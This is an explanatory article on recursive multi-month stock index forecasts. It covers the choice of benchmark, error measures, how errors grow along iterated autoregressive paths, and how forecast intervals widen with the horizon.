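# Recursive multi-month forecasts of stock indices: how their errors grow and whether they carry information

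## What a multi-month index forecast is and what it must beat

A recursive multi-month forecast of a stock index is a path of predicted monthly values, made by running a one-month model repeatedly. The model first predicts next month from the data to date. It then runs again with that prediction added to the data to predict the month after, and twelve such runs give a path for a year. Errors can build up along the path. Separately, the model may have contained no useful information about future returns to begin with. Judging either problem requires a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters because stock indices have tended to rise, so a forecast that simply predicts a rise will often look good.

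### The quantity to forecast

A stock index is a number that tracks the value of a basket of shares. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large US firms, weights companies in most of its equity indices in proportion to the market value of the shares that investors can trade. Its *Index Mathematics Methodology* calculates an index by dividing the basket's total market value by a scaling factor, called the divisor, to get a manageable number. When a company joins or leaves, the provider changes the divisor so that the swap alone does not move the index.

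The usually quoted index level leaves out dividends. Its percentage change is the price return, while the total return also includes dividends and assumes they are reinvested. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Daily Index Insights* (2026) reports that from May 1977 to early 2026 the S&P 500 grew 9.1% a year without dividends and 12.1% a year with them, or a cumulative 6,894% and 25,492%.

Academic studies mostly forecast the equity premium, which is the stock market's return minus the return on safe short-term debt. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, report that it averaged 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. A forecast of the S&P 500 for next December predicts the index's price level, so a result about the equity premium applies to it only after adding the expected interest rate and subtracting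 expected dividends.

Most of the arithmetic is easier in log returns, which are changes in the natural logarithm of the index. A log return is almost the same as a percentage change for small moves, but the two differ for large ones. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) reports a log return of −24.5% for the S&P 500 in October 1987, which is a fall of about 21.7%. Twelve monthly log returns sum to the annual one. A forecast of the log index h months ahead (h is the horizon) is therefore today's log index plus the h predicted monthly log returns.

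### The random walk

In the simplest model of an index, the random walk, each month's change is independent of everything that came before it. Writing p(t) for the log index at the end of month t,

p(t+1) = p(t) + μ + ε(t+1)

where μ is the drift, the average log return per month, and ε is a shock with an average of zero that nothing in the past helps to predict. If μ is zero, the forecast for every horizon is today's value, a horizontal line. If μ is not zero, the forecast is p(t) + hμ, a sloping line that starts afresh from the latest value each month. The uncertainty around either line grows with the horizon.

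Nau judged the S&P 500 to be an almost perfect random walk, based on its monthly closing values from January 1950 to July 2009. The average log change was 0.57% a month, with a standard deviation of 4.2%, and changes in one month had no significant correlation with changes in earlier months. The fit was worse in the tails, where there were more big falls than expected under a normal distribution.

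Competition among traders is one reason to expect this. If past prices showed that the index would rise 5% next month, traders who saw this would buy at once and push the price up until the expected gain was gone, as Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* explains. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that a stable pattern therefore tends to disappear once many investors have found it. The drift can still differ from zero and change over time. Investors want payment for bearing risk, and if they want more of it in bad times than in good ones, returns will be partly predictable even though no one has missed an easy profit.

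### Recursive and direct forecasts

Take a model in which part of one month's log return carries over into the next:

r(t+1) = 0.4% + 0.2 × r(t)

The 0.2 is invented, and large enough to make the steps visible. Suppose the index stands at 5,000 and has just gained 2%. The model predicts 0.4% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8% for the first month. For the second month it needs the first month's return, which isn't known yet, so the forecaster uses the predicted 0.8% and gets 0.4% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 0.56%. The two predictions add up to 1.36%, which puts the index at about 5,068. This is the recursive forecast, which most econometricians call iterated, including Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*.

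A direct forecast skips the intermediate month. The forecaster regresses historical two-month returns on the return of the month just before them, then applies the fitted equation once. If the one-month model above were exactly right, then with unlimited data this regression would converge to 0.88% + 0.24 × r(t), which also gives 1.36%. If the model is wrong or the history is short, the two methods give different forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the recursive method estimates its coefficients more precisely, while the direct method is less affected when the one-month model is wrong. Theory does not determine which effect is larger.

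Over twelve months, the monthly predictions in the example are 0.8%, 0.56%, 0.51%, 0.50%, and then stay at the model's long-run average of 0.5%. They sum to about 6.4%, of which 6.0 points are drift. The other 0.4 points come from the latest data, almost all of them in the first two months. A year-ahead path from a model like this is therefore nearly a forecast of average growth, and comparing it with a forecast of no growth mostly tests whether the index grows on average.

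### Measures of error

Let y be the actual log return over the h months after a forecast, f the predicted one, and N the number of forecasts. The two usual measures are

mean squared error: MSE = (1/N) Σ (y − f)²

mean absolute error: MAE = (1/N) Σ |y − f|

Since the forecaster knows today's index, an error in the h-month log return equals the error in the future log level. Squared error gives more weight to extreme months than absolute error does. In Nau's data, October 1987 adds as much to a sum of squared errors as about 34 months with errors of one standard deviation, but only as much as about six such months to a sum of absolute errors. A ranking by mean squared error can therefore depend on a handful of months.

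Either number means little alone, so researchers report it relative to a benchmark. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, divided each model's mean absolute error by that of a no-change forecast, so that a ratio below one favours the model. The commoner statistic is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(benchmark)

"Out of sample" means that each forecast uses only data from before the period it covers. An out-of-sample R² of zero means that the forecast ties with the benchmark, and 0.05 means that its mean squared error is 5% lower. For the US market, Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used the historical average return as the benchmark, recomputing it at each date from the returns up to then.

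They also point out that a regression must estimate at least one more coefficient than the average does. The error in that estimate makes the forecasts less accurate, so if returns are truly unpredictable, the expected out-of-sample R² is below zero. A result of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence that some predictability exists, but it is not evidence that someone using the regression would have forecast better than someone using the average, which is what Campbell and Thompson asked.

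### Two benchmarks, and the drift between them

The no-change forecast is the index's current level, and the historical-average forecast is that level grown at the index's past average rate. They correspond to a random walk without and with drift, respectively, and the gap between them depends on the horizon.

Suppose log growth averages 6% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, close to the post-war S&P 500 without dividends, and that months are independent. Over a horizon of h years the no-change forecast misses by the accumulated drift, 0.06h, plus the accumulated shocks, whose variance is 0.15² × h. Its mean squared error is

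(0.06h)² + 0.15² × h

A forecaster who knows the drift removes the first term and is left with the second.

| Horizon | Error from ignoring the drift (squared) | Variance of the shocks | Cut in mean squared error from adding the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.000025 | 0.001875 | 1.3% |
| 3 months | 0.000225 | 0.005625 | 3.8% |
| 12 months | 0.0036 | 0.0225 | 13.8% |
| 24 months | 0.0144 | 0.0450 | 24.2% |
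| 5 years | 0.0900 | 0.1125 | 44.4% |

The first term grows with the square of the horizon and the second in proportion to it, so the cut rises from 1.3% to about 14% within a year, though the forecaster's skill is the same in every row. A twelve-month forecast can therefore beat the no-change forecast by a margin that would be remarkable in this field, even if it contains no information except that markets tend to rise. For a total-return index, with the 12.1% annual growth since 1977 and the same 15% standard deviation, the margin is about 37%.

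A forecast can therefore beat one benchmark and lose to the other. Under the same assumptions, a twelve-month forecast with a mean squared error 10% below that of a no-change forecast has an R² of 0.10 against no change and about −0.04 against the known drift. Either figure could be reported as "out-of-sample R²". *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), a paper on forecasting power prices, notes that the convention in finance is to use zero as the benchmark return for individual stocks and the historical mean for a market index. The difference is not negligible even at one month, where the 1.3% in the table is three times the 0.43% that Campbell and Thompson reported for one of their better monthly predictors, a smoothed ratio of earnings to prices.

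The true drift is unknown and has to be estimated. An estimate from n years of data has a standard error of 15% divided by the square root of n, or about 2.1 percentage points after fifty years. Using this estimate instead of the true drift reduces the twelve-month gain from 13.8% to about 12%. If the true drift stays constant, an estimated drift beats a no-change forecast on average once the history exceeds about six years. Nau is more cautious and stresses how much the estimate depends on the starting date.

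The historical average is also harder to beat when it is estimated from a longer history. Campbell and Thompson computed theirs from returns back to 1871 and did not adjust for the regressions' shorter data, reasoning that real investors had the long record too. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), which tests whether language models' readings of news predict monthly market returns, starts its average in 1996 and its forecasts in 2006. With ten years of data, estimation error alone raises the average's one-month mean squared error by about 0.8%. That is small, but monthly R² values are usually small too, so the error can affect the comparison. Few predictors have continued to beat a well-estimated average. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined 29 variables from later papers and found that more than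 a third were no longer significant even in sample, and that half of the others did poorly out of sample.

### Three senses of "carries information"

Saying that an index forecast carries information may mean that it beats a forecast of no change, that it beats the historical average, or that it improves a decision or a stated probability.

A no-change forecast is easy to beat for an index a year ahead, for the reasons in the table. It is much harder to beat for a series without an obvious trend. Duke University calculated that the average change in the daily dollar–euro exchange rate from 1999 to 2014 was only a tenth of its standard error, so there was no drift worth adding to the forecast. The no-change forecast is also hard to beat at very short horizons, where some models fail to do so despite scoring well on other measures. In Upadhyay's test, predicted and actual price levels had a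 correlation above 0.9996, but the no-change forecast had a higher one. A forecaster shows that it can tell better periods from worse ones by beating the historical average.

Average error alone does not capture the remaining sense. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why profit-seeking firms pay for forecasts that are hardly more accurate than naive ones, and found only very weak relationships between the usual error measures and the profits from the forecasts. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues more generally that the evaluation of a forecast should be tied to the decision it is used for.

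Campbell and Thompson worked out how much a small R² helps an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe asset and cares about the mean and variance of returns. They showed that the investor should compare it with the squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation. For US stocks since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, and its square was about 1.2%. An R² of 0.43% therefore raises the investor's average monthly return above the safe rate by roughly 0.43/1.2, or 36%. Part of that gain compensates for extra risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. Even so, an R² of half a percent can be useful. An R² of 20% in monthly data should arouse suspicion, because anyone who could forecast that well would be implausibly rich. Larger values are more believable at longer horizons, because the squared Sharpe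 ratio also grows with the horizon.

A forecaster can improve the probability forecast without changing the point forecast. If log returns are normally distributed with an expected value of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 15%, the chance that the index is higher in a year is about 66%. With the same expected return, the chance rises to 73% if the forecaster can tell that the year will be calm, with a standard deviation of 10%, and falls to 59% if it will be turbulent, with a standard deviation of 25%. Christoffersen and Diebold (2003) showed in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* that if volatility is predictable and the expected return is not zero, the sign of the return is also predictable, most likely at horizons between a day and a year. Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006) tested such forecasts in several developed markets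 in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*. They had some success on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one for a rise, zero for a fall).

Drift also affects this score. A forecaster who gives a 66% chance of a rise every year, without looking at any data, has an expected Brier score of about 0.226 in this example, against 0.25 for one who always says 50%. A probability forecast for an index has to score better than a constant forecast of the long-run frequency of rises before it shows that it carries information about a particular year.

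## How error grows when a one-step model is repeated

A recursive forecast can miss for three reasons. Shocks that the data could not predict arrive after the forecast date. The model's coefficients, estimated from a limited history, differ from their true values. And the equation may have the wrong form, for example because it leaves out a predictor or treats a nonlinear relation as linear. Ben Taieb and Atiya's *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting* splits mean squared error in much the same way, into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible forecast would make, bias is the model's average miss across all the histories it could have been fitted to, and variance is how widely its forecasts scatter across those histories.

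*Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting* (Chevillon, 2005) also attributes forecast error to changes in the economy after the model was fitted and to mismeasured starting data. Mismeasurement hardly matters for the index itself, because its closing value is public and exact. It does matter if the model also uses economic statistics, because agencies later revise them.

Only part of the error in a recursive forecast, and often a small part, compounds because the model uses its own predictions as inputs, which is the explanation forecasters often give.

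### The error of a perfect model

The simplest model in which the past matters is the first-order autoregression

y(t) = φ y(t−1) + ε(t)

Here y is a series measured from its long-run mean, φ is the share of one month's value that carries over to the next, and the shocks ε are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the forecaster knows φ exactly, the forecast for next month is φy(t). Each further month multiplies the forecast by φ, so the forecast for h months ahead is φ^h y(t).

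To find the error, substitute the equation into itself. Two months ahead,

y(t+2) = φ² y(t) + φ ε(t+1) + ε(t+2)

and h months ahead,

y(t+h) = φ^h y(t) + ε(t+h) + φ ε(t+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1) ε(t+1)

The forecast accounts for φ^h y(t), so the error is the rest, a weighted sum of h shocks. Since they are independent, their variances add:

variance of the error = σ² (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1))) = σ² (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

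Hitchcock gives the same formula in *Chapter 9* of a time-series course at the University of South Carolina. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the error variance levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), which is the variance of the series itself. Forecasts for the distant future then approach the mean of the series, and their typical error approaches its standard deviation. If φ = 1, the series is a random walk and all h shocks count in full, so the error variance is hσ² and the typical error grows as √h. If |φ| > 1, the effect of each shock grows over time and the error grows exponentially.

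| φ | 1 month | 12 months | 60 months | 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.98 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 1.02 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 53.3 |

The entries are standard deviations of the forecast error in multiples of σ. The last three rows are close together at one year but differ by a factor of ten at ten years. What the model implies about the next decade therefore depends on small differences in φ that would be very hard to detect from monthly errors.

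A direct forecast, fitted to the h-month outcome, would miss the same shocks, so none of this error comes from feeding predictions back in. In the comparison by Clements and Hendry that Chevillon reviews, this sum of shocks is the only part of the error that direct and recursive forecasts share.

### Small mistakes at every step

Now let the model be slightly wrong. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), a paper on neural networks that predict physical motion, derives an exact expression for the accumulated error. For a single series it reduces to

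error after h months = Σ a^(h−j) [d(j) + ε(j)], summed over j = 1, …, h

where a is the slope of the fitted model and d(j) is the mistake it would have made about month j if it had been given the true data for the month before. An early mistake thus reaches month h multiplied by a once for every month in between. The same three patterns of growth follow, now governed by the fitted slope. Mistakes of opposite sign cancel, so the error need not rise every month.

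Suppose a nonlinear model's one-step mistake never exceeds δ, and the model never magnifies the difference between two inputs by more than a factor L. *SJEPA* (2026), another paper on learned models of motion, shows that the error after h steps, starting from exact data, is at most δ(L^h − 1)/(L − 1), or hδ if L = 1. The error stays well below this bound when the one-step mistakes partly cancel.

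A forecast of the log index adds up monthly predictions, so a constant bias of b a month becomes hb after h months. A model that is too optimistic by 0.1 percentage points a month is 1.2 points too high after a year and 6 points too high after five. The standard deviation of the accumulated shocks grows only as √h. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.3%, a bias of half a point a month is small next to the shocks at first, but the accumulated bias equals that of the shocks after about 75 months.

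An error in the estimated drift grows in proportion to the forecast horizon. The earlier estimate from fifty years of data had a standard error of 2.1 points a year, which adds up to about 2 points at one year and 21 at ten. The shocks contribute 15 points at one year and 47 at ten.

Yang (2026), in *Leaky-Integrator Reconstruction*, tested whether summation or feedback causes more error. He trained nine small models to predict the next change in each of twenty series, including the daily S&P 500, and ran them recursively for 336 steps, or about sixteen months of trading for a stock index. He measured errors in multiples of each series' standard deviation in the training data. Seven of the eight neural networks had average errors between 1.6 and 3.8, while a linear autoregression had 0.80. Yang then gave three of the networks the true past at every step, so that no prediction was fed back,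 and added up their predicted changes. The average error was 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the recursive runs, so adding up biased predictions was enough to produce large errors without feedback.

Yang's remedy shrinks each predicted change by a further tenth at every later step, so that old mistakes fade. It reduced the neural networks' average error on nineteen of the twenty series. The exception was the S&P 500, where the error rose from 0.90 to 0.96, probably because the remedy also removes drift. A steady predicted gain of μ per step adds up to at most 10μ, however long the forecast. The models were small and Yang trained most of them only once, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison with and without feedback.

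### A model of the index level

An autoregression with φ = 0.98, fitted to the log index's gap from a long-run trend line, predicts that 2% of the gap closes each month and 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% within a year. If the log index is 0.30 above the trend, which puts the index 35% above it, the predicted loss relative to the trend is 0.6 log points after one month, 6.5 after a year and 21 after five years.

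If the index is a random walk with drift, the gap has no tendency to close, and the whole predicted loss is a mistake. With a yearly standard deviation of 15% and this starting gap, the mistake adds 1.9% to the mean squared error at one month, 18.5% at one year and 39% at five years. A test of one-month forecasts could therefore easily miss a flaw that makes long-horizon forecasts much worse.

Least squares tends to estimate a slope slightly below one even when the data follow a random walk, whose true slope is one. Chevillon reviews a case in which neighbouring changes in the random walk partly offset each other. A simple autoregression that ignores this offsetting underestimates the slope further. This extra shortfall grows in proportion to h when the model is iterated, but not in a direct regression.

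A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake, assuming a random walk when the index returns to its trend. In the example, the forecast would then leave out a 6.5-point pull toward the trend. The long-horizon regressions discussed later provide evidence on whether stock prices have such a pull.

### A model of monthly returns

Fitting the same equation to monthly returns, measured from their average, gives a very different forecast. If φ = 0.1, the model explains φ², or 1%, of the variance in next month's return, which would be a respectable R² for stock returns. The predictions soon return to the average, as in the earlier example with a slope of 0.2. After a month with a return 5 percentage points above average, the next three predictions are above average by 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 points, so from the third month on the predicted path of the index is practically a straight line in logs.

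The predicted part of the twelve-month return is r(t) × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …), or 0.111 r(t). Its variance is 0.0123 times that of a monthly return. The variance of the twelve-month return itself is 14.4 times the monthly variance. It would be 12 times if the months were uncorrelated, and the correlation between them adds the other 2.4. The R² is the ratio of the two variances, 0.0123/14.4, or 0.09%.

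| Length of return | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00% |
| 2 months | 0.55% |
| 3 months | 0.36% |
| 6 months | 0.17% |
| 12 months | 0.09% |

The model in this example is exactly right and the forecaster knows its coefficients, so accumulated errors do not cause the decline. It occurs because the information concerns only the next month or two, and the other months of the year add variance that it cannot explain. An investor who can trade every month can use a new forecast each time that explains 1% of that month's variance, while one who must commit for a year on today's forecast gets almost nothing beyond the average return. A predictor that changes slowly, such as the dividend yield, would keep the monthly forecasts away from the average for longer.

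### Why repetition adds no information

When the model predicts the second month, its inputs include its own prediction for the first month. It computed that prediction from the data up to today, so the prediction adds no information about the future beyond what is already in the data. Chevillon calls this input "pseudo information".

However many times the model runs, its forecast for month h depends only on the starting data. For the autoregression, that forecast is φ^h y(t), so a chart of the next twelve months shows twelve multiples of y(t). Adding randomly drawn shocks makes the path look more like a real index, and many such paths can show how uncertain the forecast is, but the wiggles in any one path don't help predict which months will be good.

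Recursion adds the assumption that the one-month relation will hold unchanged in every month of the path. This assumption is valuable if it is true, because fifty years of data contain 600 one-month outcomes to learn from but only fifty separate one-year outcomes. The risk is that the forecast repeats the same mistake at every step if the assumption is false.

### Uncertain coefficients

In practice the forecaster has an estimate of φ instead of the true value. If the estimate is too high by a small amount Δ, the h-month coefficient φ^h is too high by about hφ^(h−1)Δ, since hφ^(h−1) is the derivative of φ^h. The squared error from this source is therefore the one-month figure multiplied by

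h² φ^(2(h−1))

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, generalise this to models with several coefficients. They collect the derivatives of all the h-step coefficients with respect to all the one-step coefficients in a table called the Jacobian, J. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated one-step coefficients and Q holds the average products of the predictors, the part of the mean squared error that comes from estimation is approximately

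EV(h) ≈ tr(J Σ Jᵀ Q) = T(h) × EV(1)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The multiplier T(h) measures how sensitive the repeated model is to its own coefficients. The approximation requires small estimation errors that are independent of the data from which the forecast starts. Green and colleagues checked it at two steps by fitting second-order autoregressions to simulated series of 10,000 observations, 50 times for each setting. The match was almost perfect when the data contained little measurement noise, and got worse as noise biased the estimated coefficients.

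For a slope of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.04 at two months and soon becomes negligible. For a slope of 0.98, it is 92 at twelve months, peaks near 345 at about fifty months, and then falls, because a slope below one eventually brings every forecast to the mean. For a slope of 1, it is h², or 144 at twelve months.

A multiplier of 92 sounds disastrous, but it applies to a very small number. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, quote an approximation by Fuller and Hasza for a model with an estimated intercept and n observations:

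added error ≈ σ²/(n − 1) × [h² φ^(2(h−1)) + ((1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ))²]

The first term in the brackets is the multiplier just derived, and the other comes from the intercept. With φ = 0.98 and fifty years of monthly data, estimation adds about 0.35σ² to the 9.7σ² from the shocks at twelve months, an increase of 3.6%. With ten years of data, the increase is about 18%.

Magnus and Pesaran also calculated the exact error for very short samples. With 20 observations and a true slope of 0.9, the mean squared error four steps ahead is 4.12σ², compared with 3.00σ² if the coefficients were known. The approximation gives 4.07σ². It is less accurate near a slope of one. At 0.99 it gives 5.49σ², while the exact figure is 5.15σ².

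In their results, when the true slope is zero, the error falls with the horizon, from 1.11σ² at one step to 1.05σ² at four, because the estimated slope is pure noise and raising a small number to the fourth power almost removes it. But the expected squared error is infinite at horizons beyond about half the length of the sample, because the estimated slope has a tiny chance of being very large and forecasting h steps ahead raises it to the power h.

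### A model of the wrong form

Green and colleagues dispute, for linear models, forecasters' common claim that recursive forecasts are more biased than direct ones when the model is wrong. They prove that for any two-step equation with two lags, there is a one-step equation that reproduces it exactly when applied twice.

Even when such an equation exists, the forecaster may not find it. Ordinary estimation picks the coefficients that fit best one month ahead, which may not be the ones that work best when repeated. With a single lag, a suitable equation may not exist, because applying the slope φ twice gives φ², which is never negative, while the best two-step coefficient may be negative.

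The cost can be calculated for a first-order autoregression fitted to some other stationary process. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between values one and two months apart. By a formula from Bhansali that Chevillon reproduces, the recursive two-step forecast has a larger mean squared error than the direct one by a fraction

(ρ₂ − ρ₁²)² / (1 − ρ₂²)

If ρ₁ is 0.1 and ρ₂ is −0.1, this is 1.2%. That would be trivial for most series, but it is as large as the predictability of stock returns.

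Nonlinear models have a further problem that even unlimited data would not remove. The recursive method feeds the average outcome for next month into the equation, but when the equation is curved, this gives a different result from averaging its output over all the possible outcomes. Ben Taieb and Atiya show that for a true relation f, the two-step forecast is off by about ½σ²f″, where f″ is the second derivative of f, a measure of its curvature.

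The effect can be large. Take an invented rule in which big moves in either direction lead to gains:

r(t+1) = 2 r(t)² + ε(t+1)

If the expected return is twice the square of the previous month's return, a recursive forecast made after a 10% fall is 2% for the first month, 0.08% for the second and almost zero after that. But shocks of 4.3% a month will keep moving actual returns away from zero, and a move in either direction raises the expected return for the following month. The squared return averages about 0.0019, so the true average return is twice that, about 0.38% a month or 4.6% a year. The recursive forecast misses this average return entirely, even though the equation is exactly right. A forecaster can avoid this error by simulating many paths with random shocks and averaging them.

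Green and colleagues point out that repeating a nonlinear equation also produces a more complex function than the original equation, which may make the forecast more or less accurate. In their test with small neural networks on electricity-transformer data, the recursive version had a lower average error and a higher variance two steps ahead. But they trained it on its two-step error, so the result does not apply to a model fitted only one step ahead.

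### Daily steps and exponential divergence

A year takes 12 monthly steps or 365 daily ones. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, argues that the daily route is far more dangerous. If the true slope is φ and the estimate is φ + δ, the wrong slope causes an error after h steps of

φ^h y − (φ + δ)^h y

Moreira concludes that over 365 steps even a minor bias δ leads to "exponential divergence".

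The formula is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If both slopes lie between −1 and 1, both powers shrink towards zero, and so does their difference. With a true slope of 0.98 and an estimate of 0.99, the error peaks at 25% of the starting gap after 69 steps and falls to 2.5% after 365. With a true slope of 1 and an estimate of 0.99, the error approaches the size of the starting gap but never exceeds it. With a true slope of 1 and an estimate of 1.01, the error grows exponentially, because the model multiplies the gap by almost 38 in 365 steps. Exponential divergence requires a slope above 1 in absolute value, either in the model or in the series. A forecaster can check the model's slope before making any forecast.

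Holding δ fixed while shortening the step also biases the comparison against the daily model. With 21 trading days in a month, a monthly slope of 0.98 corresponds to a daily slope of about 0.999, and an error of 0.01 would be huge on that scale. The step length doesn't affect the estimate of an index's drift. The average daily log return is the last log value minus the first, divided by the number of days, and the monthly average is the same difference divided by the number of months, so both give the same annual figure with the same error.

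Moreira tested ten models on one series, the value of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024. The table covers five models that use their own earlier outputs or states. It gives each model's percentage error in the forecast total over the planning year, averaged over eight test periods.

| Model | Monthly steps | Daily steps |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters (smoothed level, trend and season) | 19.0% | 425.9% |
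| ARIMAX (autoregression with an outside predictor) | 20.7% | 32.6% |
| SARIMAX (the same with seasonal terms) | 19.2% | 26.1% |
| XGBoost (decision trees on past values) | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 19.7% | 4.4% |

Only the Holt-Winters forecast diverged. Moreira attributes this to the model reusing its seasonal estimates over 365 steps. But standard Holt-Winters also extends the latest trend in a straight line, so an error in the estimated trend would make the forecast error grow in proportion to h, as any constant bias does, and 365 steps are enough to ruin the forecast. The two autoregressions got moderately worse and the other two models improved. The study used one series and trained each neural network once, so the LSTM's 4.4% may be partly luck, but the results do not support a general rule that daily recursion diverges.

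### The contrast with chaos

Small errors do grow exponentially in chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but magnify tiny differences in their starting point. A standard example is the Hénon map:

x(t+1) = 1 − 1.4 x(t)² + 0.3 x(t−1)

The Hénon map has no random shocks, so a forecaster with the exact rule and exact starting values would never be wrong. In *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing*, Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on data from this map and ran them recursively. The errors grew roughly exponentially, at a rate slightly above the map's Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which two nearby starting points move apart. The exponent is about 0.42 per step, so an error grows by about half at each step, and an error of one millionth reaches one tenth in fewer than thirty steps.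 Averaging the forecasts of 100 networks made the errors smaller but did not slow their growth.

Better modelling cannot remove this growth. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), a paper on neural solvers for physical equations, explains that any model which faithfully reproduces chaotic motion must magnify small differences at least as fast as the real system does.

In a random walk, two forecasts that start 1% apart are still 1% apart a year later, and the uncertainty comes from shocks that have not happened yet. Measuring the present more precisely therefore does not improve forecasts of an index that follows a random walk, because today's level is already known exactly. It does help in a chaotic system such as the Hénon map, where halving the initial error adds between one and two steps of useful forecast.

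## Why forecast intervals widen, and by how much

A forecast interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. If the index is a random walk with drift, the interval's width depends on the shocks still to come and on how precisely the forecaster knows the drift.

### The formula for a random walk

Suppose the forecaster estimates the monthly drift μ by m, the average log return over the past T months. The forecast of the log index h months ahead is then p(t) + hm. The actual value will be p(t) + hμ plus h shocks, so

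forecast error = h(μ − m) + ε(t+1) + … + ε(t+h)

If each monthly shock has standard deviation σ, the average of T independent returns has variance σ²/T. Multiplying the error in m by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/T. The h future shocks have a combined variance of hσ². They are independent of the past returns behind m, so the two variances add:

variance of the error = σ²(h + h²/T)

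The drift error grows faster than the error from shocks because it repeats in every month of the path. With fifty years of data, it adds 2% to the variance at one year and 20% at ten years. It adds as much variance as the shocks do when the forecast horizon equals the length of the data.

An annual standard deviation of 15% corresponds to a σ of 15%/√12, or 4.33% a month. With T = 600, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 4.33% × √12.24 = 15.1% at one year and 4.33% × √144 = 52% at ten years.

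| Horizon | Drift known | Drift estimated from 50 years | Drift estimated from 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.0% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| 5 years | 33.5% | 35.2% | 41.1% |
| 10 years | 47.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| 30 years | 82.2% | 103.9% | 164.3% |

The forecaster also has to estimate σ, but this matters less. If volatility is constant, fifty years of monthly returns give the annual standard deviation with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the drift. Daily data would make the estimate more precise.

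### An 80% interval in index points

In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. Suppose an index stands at 7,000 and its estimated drift is 6% a year. The 80% interval for the one-year log return is 6% ± 1.28 × 15.1%, or −13.4% to 25.4%. In index points, that is about 6,120 to 9,030, with a median of 7,430.

The upper end is about 1,590 points above the median and the lower end about 1,310 below it. These distances differ because the interval is symmetric in logs, and equal distances in logs are equal ratios in points. The upper end is the median multiplied by 1.21, a rise of 21%, and the lower end is the median divided by 1.21, a fall of 18%. The asymmetry increases with the horizon. At ten years the interval runs from about 6,550 to 24,800 around a median of 12,750.

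For the same reason, the average outcome is higher than the median. If log returns are normal, the average is the median multiplied by e to the power of half their variance. That gives an average of about 7,520 at one year and 14,600 at ten. A single ten-year forecast for the index could therefore be 12,750 or 14,600, depending on whether the forecaster means the median or the average.

### Changing volatility and fat tails

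Volatility changes over time, and turbulent months tend to follow one another. In the autumn of 2008, for example, short-run volatility was far above its usual level, so investors almost surely expected less volatility per year over long horizons than over short ones (Pástor and Stambaugh, 2009, *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*). In unusually calm periods, they may expect the reverse.

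Suppose the usual annual standard deviation is 15%, and the gap between the current variance and its usual level shrinks by a tenth each month. If the current standard deviation is 30%, the coming year's shocks have a standard deviation of about 25%, and the 80% interval for the index at 7,000 widens to about 5,380 to 10,260. If the current standard deviation is 10%, the coming year's is about 12%, and the interval narrows to 6,340 to 8,720. Current volatility matters much less over ten years, when starting at 30% or 10% gives standard deviations of 16.8% or 14.6% per year. An interval that always uses 15% could contain the right share of one-year outcomes over many decades and still be much too narrow whenever markets are turbulent.

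Monthly returns also have fat tails, meaning that very large moves are more common than under a normal distribution, as Nau found for falls in the S&P 500. A forecaster who assumes normality can therefore make the 99% interval too narrow and the 80% interval slightly too wide. For example, a normal distribution with the same monthly standard deviation of 4.33% has an 80% interval that extends 5.5 percentage points either side of the centre and a 99% interval that extends 11.2. For a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with fat tails, and the same standard deviation, the figures are 4.9 and 13.5. The sum of twelve independent monthly returns is much closer to normal, but clusters of turbulent months slow this convergence.

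Uncertainty about σ also fattens the tails. Avramov's lecture notes, *Topics in Asset Pricing*, show that if returns are normal but their mean and variance are unknown, the forecast distribution is a Student t. The difference from a normal distribution is negligible with 600 months of data, but with only ten annual returns, a 99% interval has to extend 3.25 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of 2.58, before allowing for the uncertain drift.

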